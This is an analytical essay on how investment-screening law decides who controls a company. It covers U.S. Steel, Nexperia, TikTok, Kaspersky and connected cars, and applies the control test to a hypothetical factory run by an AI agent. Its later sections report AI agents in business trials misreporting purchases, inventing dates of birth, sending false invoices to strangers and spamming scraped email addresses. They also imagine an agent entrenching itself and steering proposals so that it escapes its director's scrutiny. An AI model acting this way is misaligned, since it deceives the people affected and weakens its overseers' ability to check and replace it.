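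The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it control under its own test, because a power to veto the closing or moving of a production facility is negative control over one of the ten important matters in the regulation. If Nippon Steel had bought only the golden share, CFIUS could probably have reviewed the deal. Nippon Steel, which owns all the ordinary shares, and the government, which holds the golden share, now both control U.S. Steel.

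In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. According to press reports, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that the President would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed it. Most mitigation agreements only limit what a foreign investor can do, but the golden share lets the government take part in running the company, and a President could use it for reasons that have little to do with security.

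### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It grew out of the semiconductor business of Philips. Between 2018 and 2020 the Chinese company Wingtech bought all of it for more than CNY 30 billion (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

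The Dutch screening law looks back only to September 2020, and Wingtech gained control of Nexperia before then. When the government became alarmed in 2025, the economic affairs minister instead invoked the Goods Availability Act, on 30 September. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) explains that this old law was meant for national emergencies. It let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European business or Europe's chip supply, while ordinary production could continue. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives serious governance shortcomings as the reason.

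The timing also had to do with American export rules. The United States had put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024, and the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia one day before the Dutch order.

On 1 October, the day after the minister's order, a separate case began in the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. That month the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

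On 11 February 2026 the court upheld those measures and ordered a full investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes careless handling of a conflict of interest. It also cites indications that the suspended director changed the company's strategy under threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues, and restricted the powers of European managers. The court said the minister's order played no part in its decision.

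The share transfer is an unusually clear example of separating ownership from control. The court states that the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, the Wingtech subsidiary that held them. Yuching has lost only its majority of the votes, and only until the proceedings end. It kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive shareholder information.

This worked much better in Nijmegen than in China. The Dutch court could change who voted the shares, but the managers in China still had the factories. After the October measures, the Chinese part of the business split from the European and Southeast Asian parts, and deliveries to customers were seriously disrupted. Wingtech and the local managers now control the Chinese subsidiaries, according to a statement by the court-appointed officials reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia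 recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese units, although its revenue held steady at $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

The minister suspended the government's order on 19 November 2025, but the court's measures remained in force. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court a week later. According to Just Auto, it argued that the judges made their first rulings in a single day without hearing the company's side.

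In May 2026 Wingtech also sued Nexperia and its managers in the Chinese city of Dongguan, seeking CNY 8 billion and the return of control. In August the court froze about CNY 2.1 billion of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia in turn sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

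On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber went further and ordered Wingtech, Zhang and others not to interfere in Nexperia's normal business and to respect the powers of the court-appointed officials, as Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) describes. Wingtech must also withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

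The officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. They deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its ownership. But Wingtech said in a stock exchange filing that the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech plans to appeal the November ruling, which it maintains has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

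As of early December 2026, Wingtech still owns Nexperia, a Dutch administrator votes nearly all the shares, and the company has in practice split in two. Temporary measures can last a long time, and this case has no obvious end. Any authority that tried to take control from whoever runs a factory day to day might have the same trouble, especially if the factory were abroad.

### What courts will review

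An investor who thinks an American President has misjudged the danger has almost no recourse, because the statute bars courts from reviewing the President's actions and findings. Companies can challenge other parts of the process in the federal appeals court in Washington, where the most important case is still Ralls v. CFIUS, from 2014.

Ralls was an American company that belonged to two executives of Sany, a Chinese maker of heavy machinery. In March 2012 it bought four small companies with rights to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls notified CFIUS after the purchase. The committee ordered it to stop building and keep off the sites, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the four companies, both without showing Ralls the evidence.

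The appeals court held that the ban on review didn't stop Ralls from challenging the procedure, and that the government had deprived the company of its property without due process. It didn't question Obama's judgement about security. Before a final decision, the government must tell a company in this position about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence behind that action and give it a chance to reply. The government argued that Ralls had given up these rights by completing the purchase without asking for clearance first. The judges rejected this, partly because the law lets companies file after a deal closes.

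Despite its court victory, Ralls settled with the government in 2015 and sold the wind farms. The right to see the government's evidence doesn't cover classified material, which may matter most in a dispute about hidden control. If an intercepted message shows that a fund manager takes orders from a foreign ministry, the company may never see the message and so can't explain it.

European courts can go further than American ones. In the Hungarian gravel quarry case, the EU's highest court itself considered whether the threat was serious enough and found that it wasn't. An American court couldn't have overruled a President's judgment on that question.

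### Whether politics decides

Courts rarely review the substance of a national security claim, so critics have few ways to challenge one, and many of them think governments stretch the term. U.S. Steel is their best American example. The buyer was from Japan, a close ally, and both presidential candidates opposed the purchase before the committee had finished reviewing it. The outcome changed five months later, in June 2025, although the buyer, the target and the vulnerability were the same. Some of what the government got then, such as the right to keep the company's name unchanged, is hard to connect with any threat.

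The official reply is that the committee reviews deals "solely to determine the effects of the transactions on the national security", and that it seeks conditions only after a risk analysis has justified them. The statute also supports treating steel as a security matter, since its first three factors concern domestic production for defence, the capacity of domestic industry, and foreign control of that industry. And a President could consistently refuse a deal in January and accept it with stronger conditions in June, because the new conditions make it a different deal.

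The point about steel is sound, and the low number of prohibitions suggests that most cases are routine. The reply is weaker on the decision itself. A candidate who announces a decision before the analysis exists hasn't relied on the analysis, and the public can't check what the committee's experts found. The statute gives the President wide discretion, since its last factor covers anything else the President or the committee considers appropriate.

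The Dutch government has a similar problem. It said its order on Nexperia was only about shortcomings at that company and wasn't directed at any country. Yet its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the order's suspension to constructive talks with the Chinese authorities and their steps to restore chip supplies, which it calls a show of goodwill. China had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants soon after the order, and carmakers were running short of chips. Better supply is relevant to a law about the availability of goods, but it doesn't correct bad governance at Nexperia, which the court's measures were still in place to address.

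## When control runs through software

After the Dutch court's measures, Nexperia's administrator could vote the shares but couldn't command the Chinese plants, because the people running them answered to someone else. Similarly, a company that can remotely change the software a business depends on has some power over that business, even if it owns no shares in it. The US government has acted against this kind of power in three prominent cases, involving the video app TikTok, the antivirus maker Kaspersky, and Chinese and Russian systems in cars.

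### The purchase that gave CFIUS its case

ByteDance, a Beijing technology company, bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok the next year. ByteDance didn't notify CFIUS, which opened a review on its own initiative in 2019. On 14 August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the order covered any property "used to enable or support" TikTok's American operation, and any data from its American users.

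So the purchase of one app gave the government a legal basis for acting on a much bigger one. If ByteDance had launched TikTok in the United States without buying another app, and found its users through advertising, CFIUS would have had no transaction to review.

Earlier that August, Trump had also used emergency economic powers, which don't depend on a purchase, to prohibit certain dealings with ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because they went beyond those powers.

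ByteDance challenged the order to sell, and in February 2021 the appeals court in Washington paused the case so the company and the Biden administration could look for a remedy short of a sale. They negotiated through 2021 and 2022. ByteDance's plan, known as Project Texas, would have put American users' data on servers run by the American company Oracle, which would also have inspected TikTok's code. Officials decided that the plan wasn't enough, and the parties never signed a mitigation agreement.

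According to the Supreme Court and Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion, the officials' main reasons were about verification. The officials said that TikTok's software was so large and complex that the government might never detect a breach, and that data sharing between ByteDance and its American subsidiary would be hard to monitor. The government also said that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American users' data to China, where it trained the recommendation algorithm that picks videos for each user. Inspectors can use locks and visitor logs to check who entered a laboratory, but there was no comparably simple way to check what a software update from Beijing would do.

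### The 2024 statute

Congress then addressed the problem with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 (text in the notes to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, 2024). The law makes it illegal for app stores and internet hosting services to help "distribute, maintain, or update" an app that a foreign adversary controls. The penalty can reach $5,000 for each American user who gets the app through the violation, which would come to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users. The Justice Department's National Security Division is responsible for enforcement, according to the department's *Foreign Adversary Apps*.

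Under the statute, a company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it is a foreign person that has its home, headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary country (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or is organised under that country's law
- such persons, alone or in combination, directly or indirectly own at least 20 per cent of it
- it is "subject to the direction or control" of anyone who meets either of the conditions above

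The 20 per cent condition is a bright line of the kind the Treasury has always refused to put into the CFIUS rules. The condition about direction or control is open-ended, and the statute doesn't define either word. A company with no Chinese shareholder could meet it if a Chinese company directed it by other means, such as a contract.

The act names ByteDance and TikTok, so it covers them whether or not they meet these conditions. They could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the President to find that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app. The President must also find that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" between the app's American operations and former affiliates under an adversary's control. Such a relationship includes cooperation on running a content recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data.

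The second finding is more unusual. Congress evidently expected that a former owner could sell its shares and still shape what Americans watched by supplying the program that chose the videos. If Congress had thought that power came only from shares and board seats, it would have required only a sale.

Unlike the CFIUS statute, the act lets courts review the President's findings. Anyone with standing can challenge a finding in the federal appeals court in Washington, normally within 90 days.

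### What the Supreme Court accepted

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the act violated the First Amendment. The government feared that China could collect Americans' personal data through the app and secretly change what the algorithm showed them. The appeals court accepted both concerns. The Supreme Court upheld the act on 17 January 2025 without a dissent, but it relied only on the data concern, finding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone.

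The US Supreme Court has never upheld a law on the ground that a foreign state controlled an algorithm. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, because what the government called covert manipulation of content might be editorial discretion to someone else. This concern matters less for a factory than for a video feed, because a factory owner has a weaker free speech claim over software that schedules furnaces.

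The ruling is more helpful to officials on another point. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, and the court answered that the government could act on a reasonable inference that China might, even if it hadn't yet. This resembles the CFIUS definition of control, which includes power "whether or not exercised".

### Who does what in the joint venture

Trump returned to office three days after the ruling. The act allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if binding agreements for a sale are in place. Trump delayed enforcement four times by executive order, then on 25 September 2025 ordered another 120-day delay and made the findings the act requires. According to *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (Trump, 2025), a new American joint venture would control the algorithm, the code and content decisions, and ByteDance and its affiliates would own less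 than 20 per cent of it.

In the same order, Trump settled the old CFIUS case by amending the 2020 divestment order. That order's prohibition would end once CFIUS signed an agreement with some of the new investors. The agreement was meant to give those investors a financial interest in keeping to the deal's security terms.

The venture began work in January 2026. Its announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three managing investors with 15 per cent each: Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. ByteDance has 19.9 per cent. Nearly a third of the venture was to go to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors, according to an internal memo cited in Axios' *TikTok signs deal for U.S. unit after yearslong saga* (2025).

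ByteDance's stake in the venture is 19.9 per cent, just below the statutory threshold of 20. Because the act adds together the stakes of everyone based in an adversary country, a Chinese fund that bought 0.1 per cent would make the venture "controlled by a foreign adversary" again, even though ByteDance's power would not have changed.

The algorithm didn't move with the shares. ByteDance kept it and licensed it to the venture, according to The Times of Israel's *TikTok finalizes deal to create US entity and retrain algorithm, avoiding ban* (2026). The work is divided like this:

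| Function | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Owning the algorithm | ByteDance, as licensor |
| Retraining, testing and updating it on American users' data | The joint venture |
| Storing the algorithm and the data | Oracle's American cloud |
| Reviewing the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Rules on what content to remove | The joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce, marketing, and links with TikTok abroad | American subsidiaries of TikTok's global business |

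The two official accounts of who retrains TikTok's algorithm don't quite match, though neither gives the job to ByteDance. Trump's order assigns retraining and monitoring of the models to "trusted security partners", while the announcement assigns retraining to the venture itself and describes Oracle's part as help with the code.

Retraining a recommendation model means using new data to adjust its predictions about what people will watch. This can remove a bias that came from the old data, but it doesn't necessarily change the model's design, such as which signals it uses or how success is measured. Those choices also affect what people see. If the venture retrains only part of the system, the rest stays as ByteDance built it.

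### Whether ByteDance lost control

If the question is about the company, the answer is probably yes. ByteDance can't outvote the other owners with 19.9 per cent, and only one of the seven directors, TikTok's chief executive Shou Chew, runs a ByteDance business. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) takes this approach. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, had to decide whether officials could use the app under a 2022 law that bans TikTok, and any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance", from government devices.

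The office concluded that "owned" means a controlling stake. It argued that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because he controls its votes, but don't call every fund that holds some of the stock an owner. It also argued that a minority shareholder couldn't undo data protections adopted by a majority of the board. On that advice, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the ban on 10 August 2026.

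Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that Congress banned TikTok by name and that users never had to switch to a new app. The opinion can answer the point about the name, because a ban based on the name alone would cover any unrelated service called TikTok. It is weaker on the software. The law also covers an app that ByteDance "developed", and the office found that this no longer described TikTok because the venture was retraining the algorithm. Its evidence was a letter from the venture's own general counsel. The argument about minority shareholders doesn't apply to a company that supplies the code, because a licensor doesn't need votes to have control.

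Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the 2024 act, told the venture's chief executive in a letter that the licence was exactly the continuing relationship that Congress had tried to end. He doubted that reviewing the code could make up for it. A Justice Department official had put TikTok's software at two billion lines and cited an Oracle estimate that a review would take three years. Even a complete review might not distinguish a change made for business reasons from one made to promote a government's message, since both would rank some videos higher and others lower.

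Markey's best argument is a hypothetical in which ByteDance hides a malicious change in what it describes as an urgent security fix. The venture can install the fix at once without a proper inspection, or inspect it and leave users exposed during the inspection. The supplier has this advantage simply because it knows the code best.

A lawsuit makes a stronger accusation. In March 2026 investors in TikTok's competitors asked the appeals court in Washington to review the deal, and a former TikTok employee then sought to join them under a pseudonym. The plaintiffs' *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the employee has detailed knowledge of a "deep and ongoing" operational relationship with ByteDance. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case.

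Fortune (2026) noted that the venture closely resembles Project Texas, the plan ByteDance had proposed years before. Oracle still stores the data and examines the code. The main changes are who owns the company and who does the retraining. This is an improvement, because new owners with a majority of the board can refuse an update that a ByteDance subsidiary would have had to accept. But officials had rejected Project Texas partly because nobody could check the two billion lines of code well enough, and the change in ownership doesn't make them easier to check.

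Markey asked whether ByteDance had handed over a copy of the code once or whether the licence involves continuing oversight, and who designs and trains each licensed model. The answers aren't public, but they could settle the dispute. ByteDance has little power left if the venture received one copy and now maintains it alone. But if ByteDance still writes the updates, it is hard to see how the deal rules out "any cooperation" on the algorithm, whoever owns the shares.

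### Rules for suppliers who invest nothing

The TikTok case began with a purchase, but the Commerce Department has powers that don't require one. In May 2019 Trump signed an order allowing the department to block dealings in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, and the department issued its first general rules under the order in January 2021.

The department can act when a transaction involves a product designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a person "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a foreign adversary, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. A transaction can be a purchase, an import, an installation, use of the product, or a continuing service, and the rules specifically mention software updates.

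The word "jurisdiction" makes the test easy to meet. A company headquartered in Moscow is under Russian jurisdiction because Russian law applies there, so the department doesn't have to prove that the Russian government ever told the company to do anything. For a company based elsewhere, the department uses a definition of control taken almost word for word from CFIUS, so it examines a product's supplier much as CFIUS examines a buyer.

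### Kaspersky

The department first used these powers to ban a supplier, Kaspersky, in June 2024. The company had its headquarters in Moscow and a British holding company, and it sold antivirus software to American homes and businesses through a subsidiary in Massachusetts. The department found that the Russian government could direct Kaspersky's operations and that no mitigation measures would address the risk.

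Antivirus software is an extreme case of a supplier keeping power over a product after selling it. To catch malicious programs, the software must be able to open nearly every file on a computer, delete what it finds and receive new instructions from its maker, sometimes several times a day. The US Commerce Department worried that Kaspersky could use this access to collect data or install harmful software. Kaspersky could also hold back an update when customers needed it.

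Under the ban, Kaspersky couldn't make new sales from 20 July 2024 or send updates to existing customers from 29 September. Those customers could lawfully keep using the software, but Kaspersky could no longer change their copies, and an antivirus program without updates soon stops being much use.

Kaspersky denied that it was a threat. It said that the department had acted on theoretical concerns and the political climate instead of examining its products, which Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify. The case did rest on what the company could do, not on a proven attack through its American products. Most CFIUS cases rest on the same kind of evidence, but the result is harder on a supplier, which loses the whole market and has no shares to sell.

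In September 2024, shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer to keep its customers protected and had sent emails about it, but many were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. Kaspersky had unintentionally shown that it could replace software on a great many American computers without their users agreeing to it at the time.

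### Cars

In January 2025 the department issued a rule for a whole category of products. It covers the systems that connect passenger vehicles to the outside world through mobile networks, Bluetooth or satellite, and the software that drives highly automated cars. Carmakers may not import or sell vehicles with software for either purpose if its supplier has the prohibited ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on importing the connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Importers and carmakers must file declarations that they comply, so they have to find out who controls their suppliers.

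The reasoning is similar to that in the Kaspersky case. Someone with remote access to a car can learn where it goes, and might be able to disable or steer it. If many of these cars are on the road, one update could affect them all at once.

The rule's treatment of older software shows most clearly that officials feared a supplier's continuing ability to change the code. New cars can still include software that a Chinese or Russian supplier produced before 17 March 2026, as long as no such supplier maintains or alters it after that date. For example, if engineers in Shanghai wrote a connectivity program in 2024 and a team in Michigan now maintains it, a carmaker can use it. If the Shanghai engineers still send the fixes, the carmaker can't use it, even if the code is identical on the day of sale. The rule also leaves out most open-source software, which anyone can inspect and change.

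This is similar to the question about ByteDance's licence. The car rule deals with it more clearly because the rule depends on who maintains the code, not on who holds 19.9 or 20 per cent of a company.

The rule does apply an ownership test to carmakers themselves. A manufacturer under Chinese or Russian control can't sell cars with these systems in the United States, wherever it builds them. Polestar, a Swedish brand whose controlling owner is Chinese, warned the department in 2024 that the proposal would effectively bar it from selling cars in the country, including those it made in South Carolina.

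### Who the government held responsible

In each case officials attributed the power to a company, and through the company to a state. They treated TikTok's algorithm as something ByteDance controlled and China could reach, because Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work. They treated Kaspersky's program as a tool that Moscow might use. In the statute and the Commerce rules, too, the party that owns, controls or directs is always a person, an organisation or a government.

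In the TikTok litigation, the government's stated interest was stopping a foreign adversary from controlling the app's algorithm. Nobody argued that the algorithm was running ByteDance, even though it makes an enormous number of choices that no employee reviews and the app's success depends on them.

Suppose the directors of a Michigan pump maker let an AI system choose the firm's suppliers, prices and staff, and approve whatever it proposes. If a developer in Shanghai hosts the system and updates it every week, the Commerce Department could examine and ban the arrangement even if nobody had bought shares in the firm. It would name the developer as the party with prohibited ties to China. If the developer is in California and no foreign adversary is involved, the department could not act under these rules, even though the developer would have the same power over the pump maker.

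The directors might instead download a model that anyone can copy and run it on the company's own servers. No outsider could then change it, so unless its developer had built in some hidden behaviour, no outsider would have the continuing power that worried officials in all three cases. The model would still make the decisions. An official who asked who was behind the software would find the pump maker and its directors, and none of these laws would let the official conclude that the model itself was in control.

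## Applying the control test to a firm managed by an AI system

CFIUS's control test may come closer than the rules on software to identifying an AI system as a company's controller, because it depends on who can decide particular matters. A hypothetical company, Hawthorn, shows how close the test comes.

Hawthorn, a Delaware corporation with a plant in Indiana and 80 employees, makes gears and bearing housings for industrial robots. Ruth Brandt owns all the shares, and Paul Keane is the only director. Three years ago Keane put an AI agent in charge of the business. The agent, an AI system that works through long tasks by itself, can use the company's email, accounting software and bank account. It drafts the budget, hires staff and signs contracts worth up to $250,000. It sends larger decisions to Keane as proposals, and he has approved all 412 he has received.

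Two outside companies keep the agent running. A software contractor in Denver, the operator, wrote the agent's standing instructions and can edit them. A large AI company, the developer, trained the model inside the agent and replaces it with a newer version every few months.

### Who decides the ten important matters

| Important matter | What happens at Hawthorn | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
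| Selling or mortgaging principal assets | The agent proposed selling a warehouse, and Keane signed | Agent |
| Merging, reorganising or dissolving the company | The question has never come up, and would need votes by Keane and Brandt | Keane and Brandt |
| Closing, moving or altering facilities | The agent proposed a second production line, and Keane signed | Agent |
| Major spending, debt, dividends and the budget | The agent drafts the budget, and Keane approves it unchanged | Agent |
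| New lines of business | The agent proposed making robot wrists, and Keane signed | Agent |
| Significant contracts | The agent signs up to its limit, and Keane signs the rest | Agent |
| Handling of confidential information | The agent wrote the policy, and nobody has reviewed it | Agent |
| Appointing and dismissing senior managers | The agent chose the plant manager, and Keane signed the letter | Agent |
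| Hiring and dismissing staff with access to sensitive technology | The agent does this alone | Agent |
| Amending the charter on any of these | This would need votes by Keane and Brandt | Keane and Brandt |

If Keane's signature is a formality, the agent decides eight of the ten. That is far more than the private equity fund decided in the regulation's example, where the fund controlled a company through 7 per cent of the votes and the right to end the company's significant contracts.

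But Hawthorn's former purchasing manager signed most of its contracts, and nobody would have called her its controller. She used authority that the company had lent her and could withdraw at any time. Keane also lent the agent its authority, through a board resolution that he could cancel with another. If Keane or Brandt can really take that authority back, the agent resembles the purchasing manager, and otherwise it resembles the fund.

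### The owner's unused power

On paper Brandt has complete control. She can replace Keane at any time, and a new director can cancel the resolution. The American definition of control includes power "whether or not exercised", so it doesn't matter that she has never used hers.

Suppose that Hawthorn's prices, drawings and machine settings are in ordinary files that its staff understand, and that replacing the agent with a human manager or another AI system would take two weeks and cost $40,000. Brandt then has control, just as a parent company does when it leaves its subsidiary's managers alone.

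Now suppose the agent has rebuilt the business around itself. The machine settings exist only in its memory. Suppliers quote prices through software that only the agent operates, and the engineers who used to run the plant have left. Replacing the agent would stop production for five months and cost $4 million, and the company is worth $9 million. If one of the agent's decisions costs Brandt $100,000, she will probably put up with it, because it would take 40 losses of that size to make dismissal worthwhile. The cost of replacing the agent roughly limits how far it can depart from her wishes before she acts.

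That limit matters less if Keane can overrule individual decisions and the company carries out his choice instead, but it matters a great deal if the plant can only do what the agent has planned.

A literal reader of the regulation would still count Brandt as a controller in both versions, because she and Keane could always dissolve the company, and dissolving it is one of the ten matters. But the US Treasury's examples distinguish between power that an investor has put aside and power that the investor can't get back. The buyer who promised not to vote for ten years could still have control, while the investor with an irrevocable agreement to stay passive had none. In the expensive version, Brandt is between the two, because no contract stops her from using her power but she would lose nearly half the company if she did. The examples deal only with legal bars, so an official would have to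 extend them to cost to conclude that she holds little more than the title. Even then, Brandt might remain a controller, since the test allows several at once, and it would be harder to show who else had become one.

### Signs an inspector could look for

The easiest sign to collect is how often Keane refuses a proposal. If he refused one in 50, the chance of 412 approvals in a row would be about 1 in 4,000, so he almost certainly refuses less often. This could be because the proposals are all good, because Keane doesn't read them, or because the agent has learned what he accepts and stopped sending anything else. An inspector could tell the first explanation from the second by slipping in ten proposals that a careful director ought to reject, such as a contract at double the market price. If Keane normally catches half of such proposals, the chance that he would sign all ten is about 1 in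 1,000.

Another sign is who holds the credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and administrator rights that let someone move money or change the company's systems. Hawthorn's bank lists Keane as the administrator of its account, but the bank sends its confirmation codes to a mailbox that the agent manages. An inspector who read only the bank's form would conclude that Keane controls the money. A better test would be to ask Keane to lock the agent out of the account while the inspector watches.

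An inspector could test how hard the AI agent would be to replace by having the company switch it off for a week and count late orders and idle machines. Companies already run similar drills for power cuts. An owner's refusal to try one would be some evidence that the agent is hard to replace.

None of these checks should depend on the agent's own records. In a 2026 trial, about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters ordered supplies through an agent named Vendo, which lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An inspector would need bank statements and delivery notes instead.

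### Businesses that AI agents have run

Vendo belongs to Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up that has run the longest series of such experiments. The company put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The first agent gave goods away, turned down good deals and wrote as though it had a body. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked. By the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's account.

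The models have also improved in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a simulated vending business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. Real customers are harder for the models to handle. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked one machine's agent into giving away its whole stock. During that time, the machine's customers decided its prices, though they had no contract with it and no shares.

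In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the task of making a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. The shop hasn't made a profit, and a reporter who visited in September found it losing money.

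Andon Labs' staff and Luna both took part in dismissing a worker in August, although Lichtenberg reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, describes such operations as having no human decision-makers. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged training, but did nothing about the worker's contract. Andon Labs' staff then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They could do so because Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers.

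People at Andon Labs started the dismissal process and had the final say. Yet an archived copy of Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and lists Luna as the owner. Luna's answers in an interview with Sherwood News also described Luna as owner and operator, with Andon Labs as a "board of advisers". None of this can be legally true, because an AI system can't own a company. A screening authority usually worries that a company's papers hide a controller. Here the publicity overstates the AI's position, and an authority that relied on it would name the wrong party as controller.

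A café in Stockholm had a similar design. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas made the coffee and received instructions through Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after about four weeks the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, which loses track of older orders. The café still passed a Swedish labour inspection.

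The newest trial, from the end of November 2026, had the least human involvement. Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting and email. The models chose what to sell, and their products included same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money, according to *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Together they lost $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models, and made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's businesses.

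In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules barred it, and wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. When sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Gemini twice made one up, and Claude declined to. Many of the services a company needs are set up for a person to open the account, so for now an AI-run firm usually leaves a trail to a real or invented person.

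In September 2026 a research group gave each of seven AI models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue after 72 hours. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The researchers cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts. They had set the goal and could stop the agents, but no person had decided to send false invoices.

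All these businesses resemble the cheap version of Hawthorn. People supplied the money, accounts and legal identity, and could end the experiment at any time. None of the businesses made parts or owned a plant. Petersson guessed in June that AI systems were ready to run vending machines and about two years from running something like Walmart. He sells the technology, so his estimate deserves some skepticism, but his own company went from one vending machine to a shop and a café in about a year.

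### Four candidates

At Hawthorn, the control test naturally starts with Brandt, the shareholder. The operator, the developer and the AI agent itself could also control the firm, and the evidence for each is different.

Whether the operator is a controller depends on what it can change. If it can edit the standing instructions without telling Keane, it can steer every decision the agent makes. A single added line telling the agent to prefer a certain steel supplier would decide who gets one of Hawthorn's most important contracts. The CFIUS definition covers power through contracts and "other means", so an operator with this freedom would be a controller alongside Brandt, even though it owns no part of Hawthorn. If Keane has to approve each edit and understands its effect, the operator is an ordinary contractor.

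Vague instructions give the operator less control. Bottleneck Labs' instruction was one sentence and left nearly every decision to the models. An operator who writes 200 pages about prices, suppliers and wages has in effect made many decisions in advance.

The developer's power is broader but less precise. A new version of the model could make the agent more cautious about debt or more willing to cut staff, at Hawthorn and at every other company that uses it. This influences Hawthorn but doesn't let the developer choose its next supplier. The developer gets closer to control if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can then cut off Hawthorn's access or change only Hawthorn's version. ByteDance's licence to TikTok raised the same question of who writes the updates. If Hawthorn runs its own copy of the model, as the pump maker could, the developer is no longer a candidate for control.

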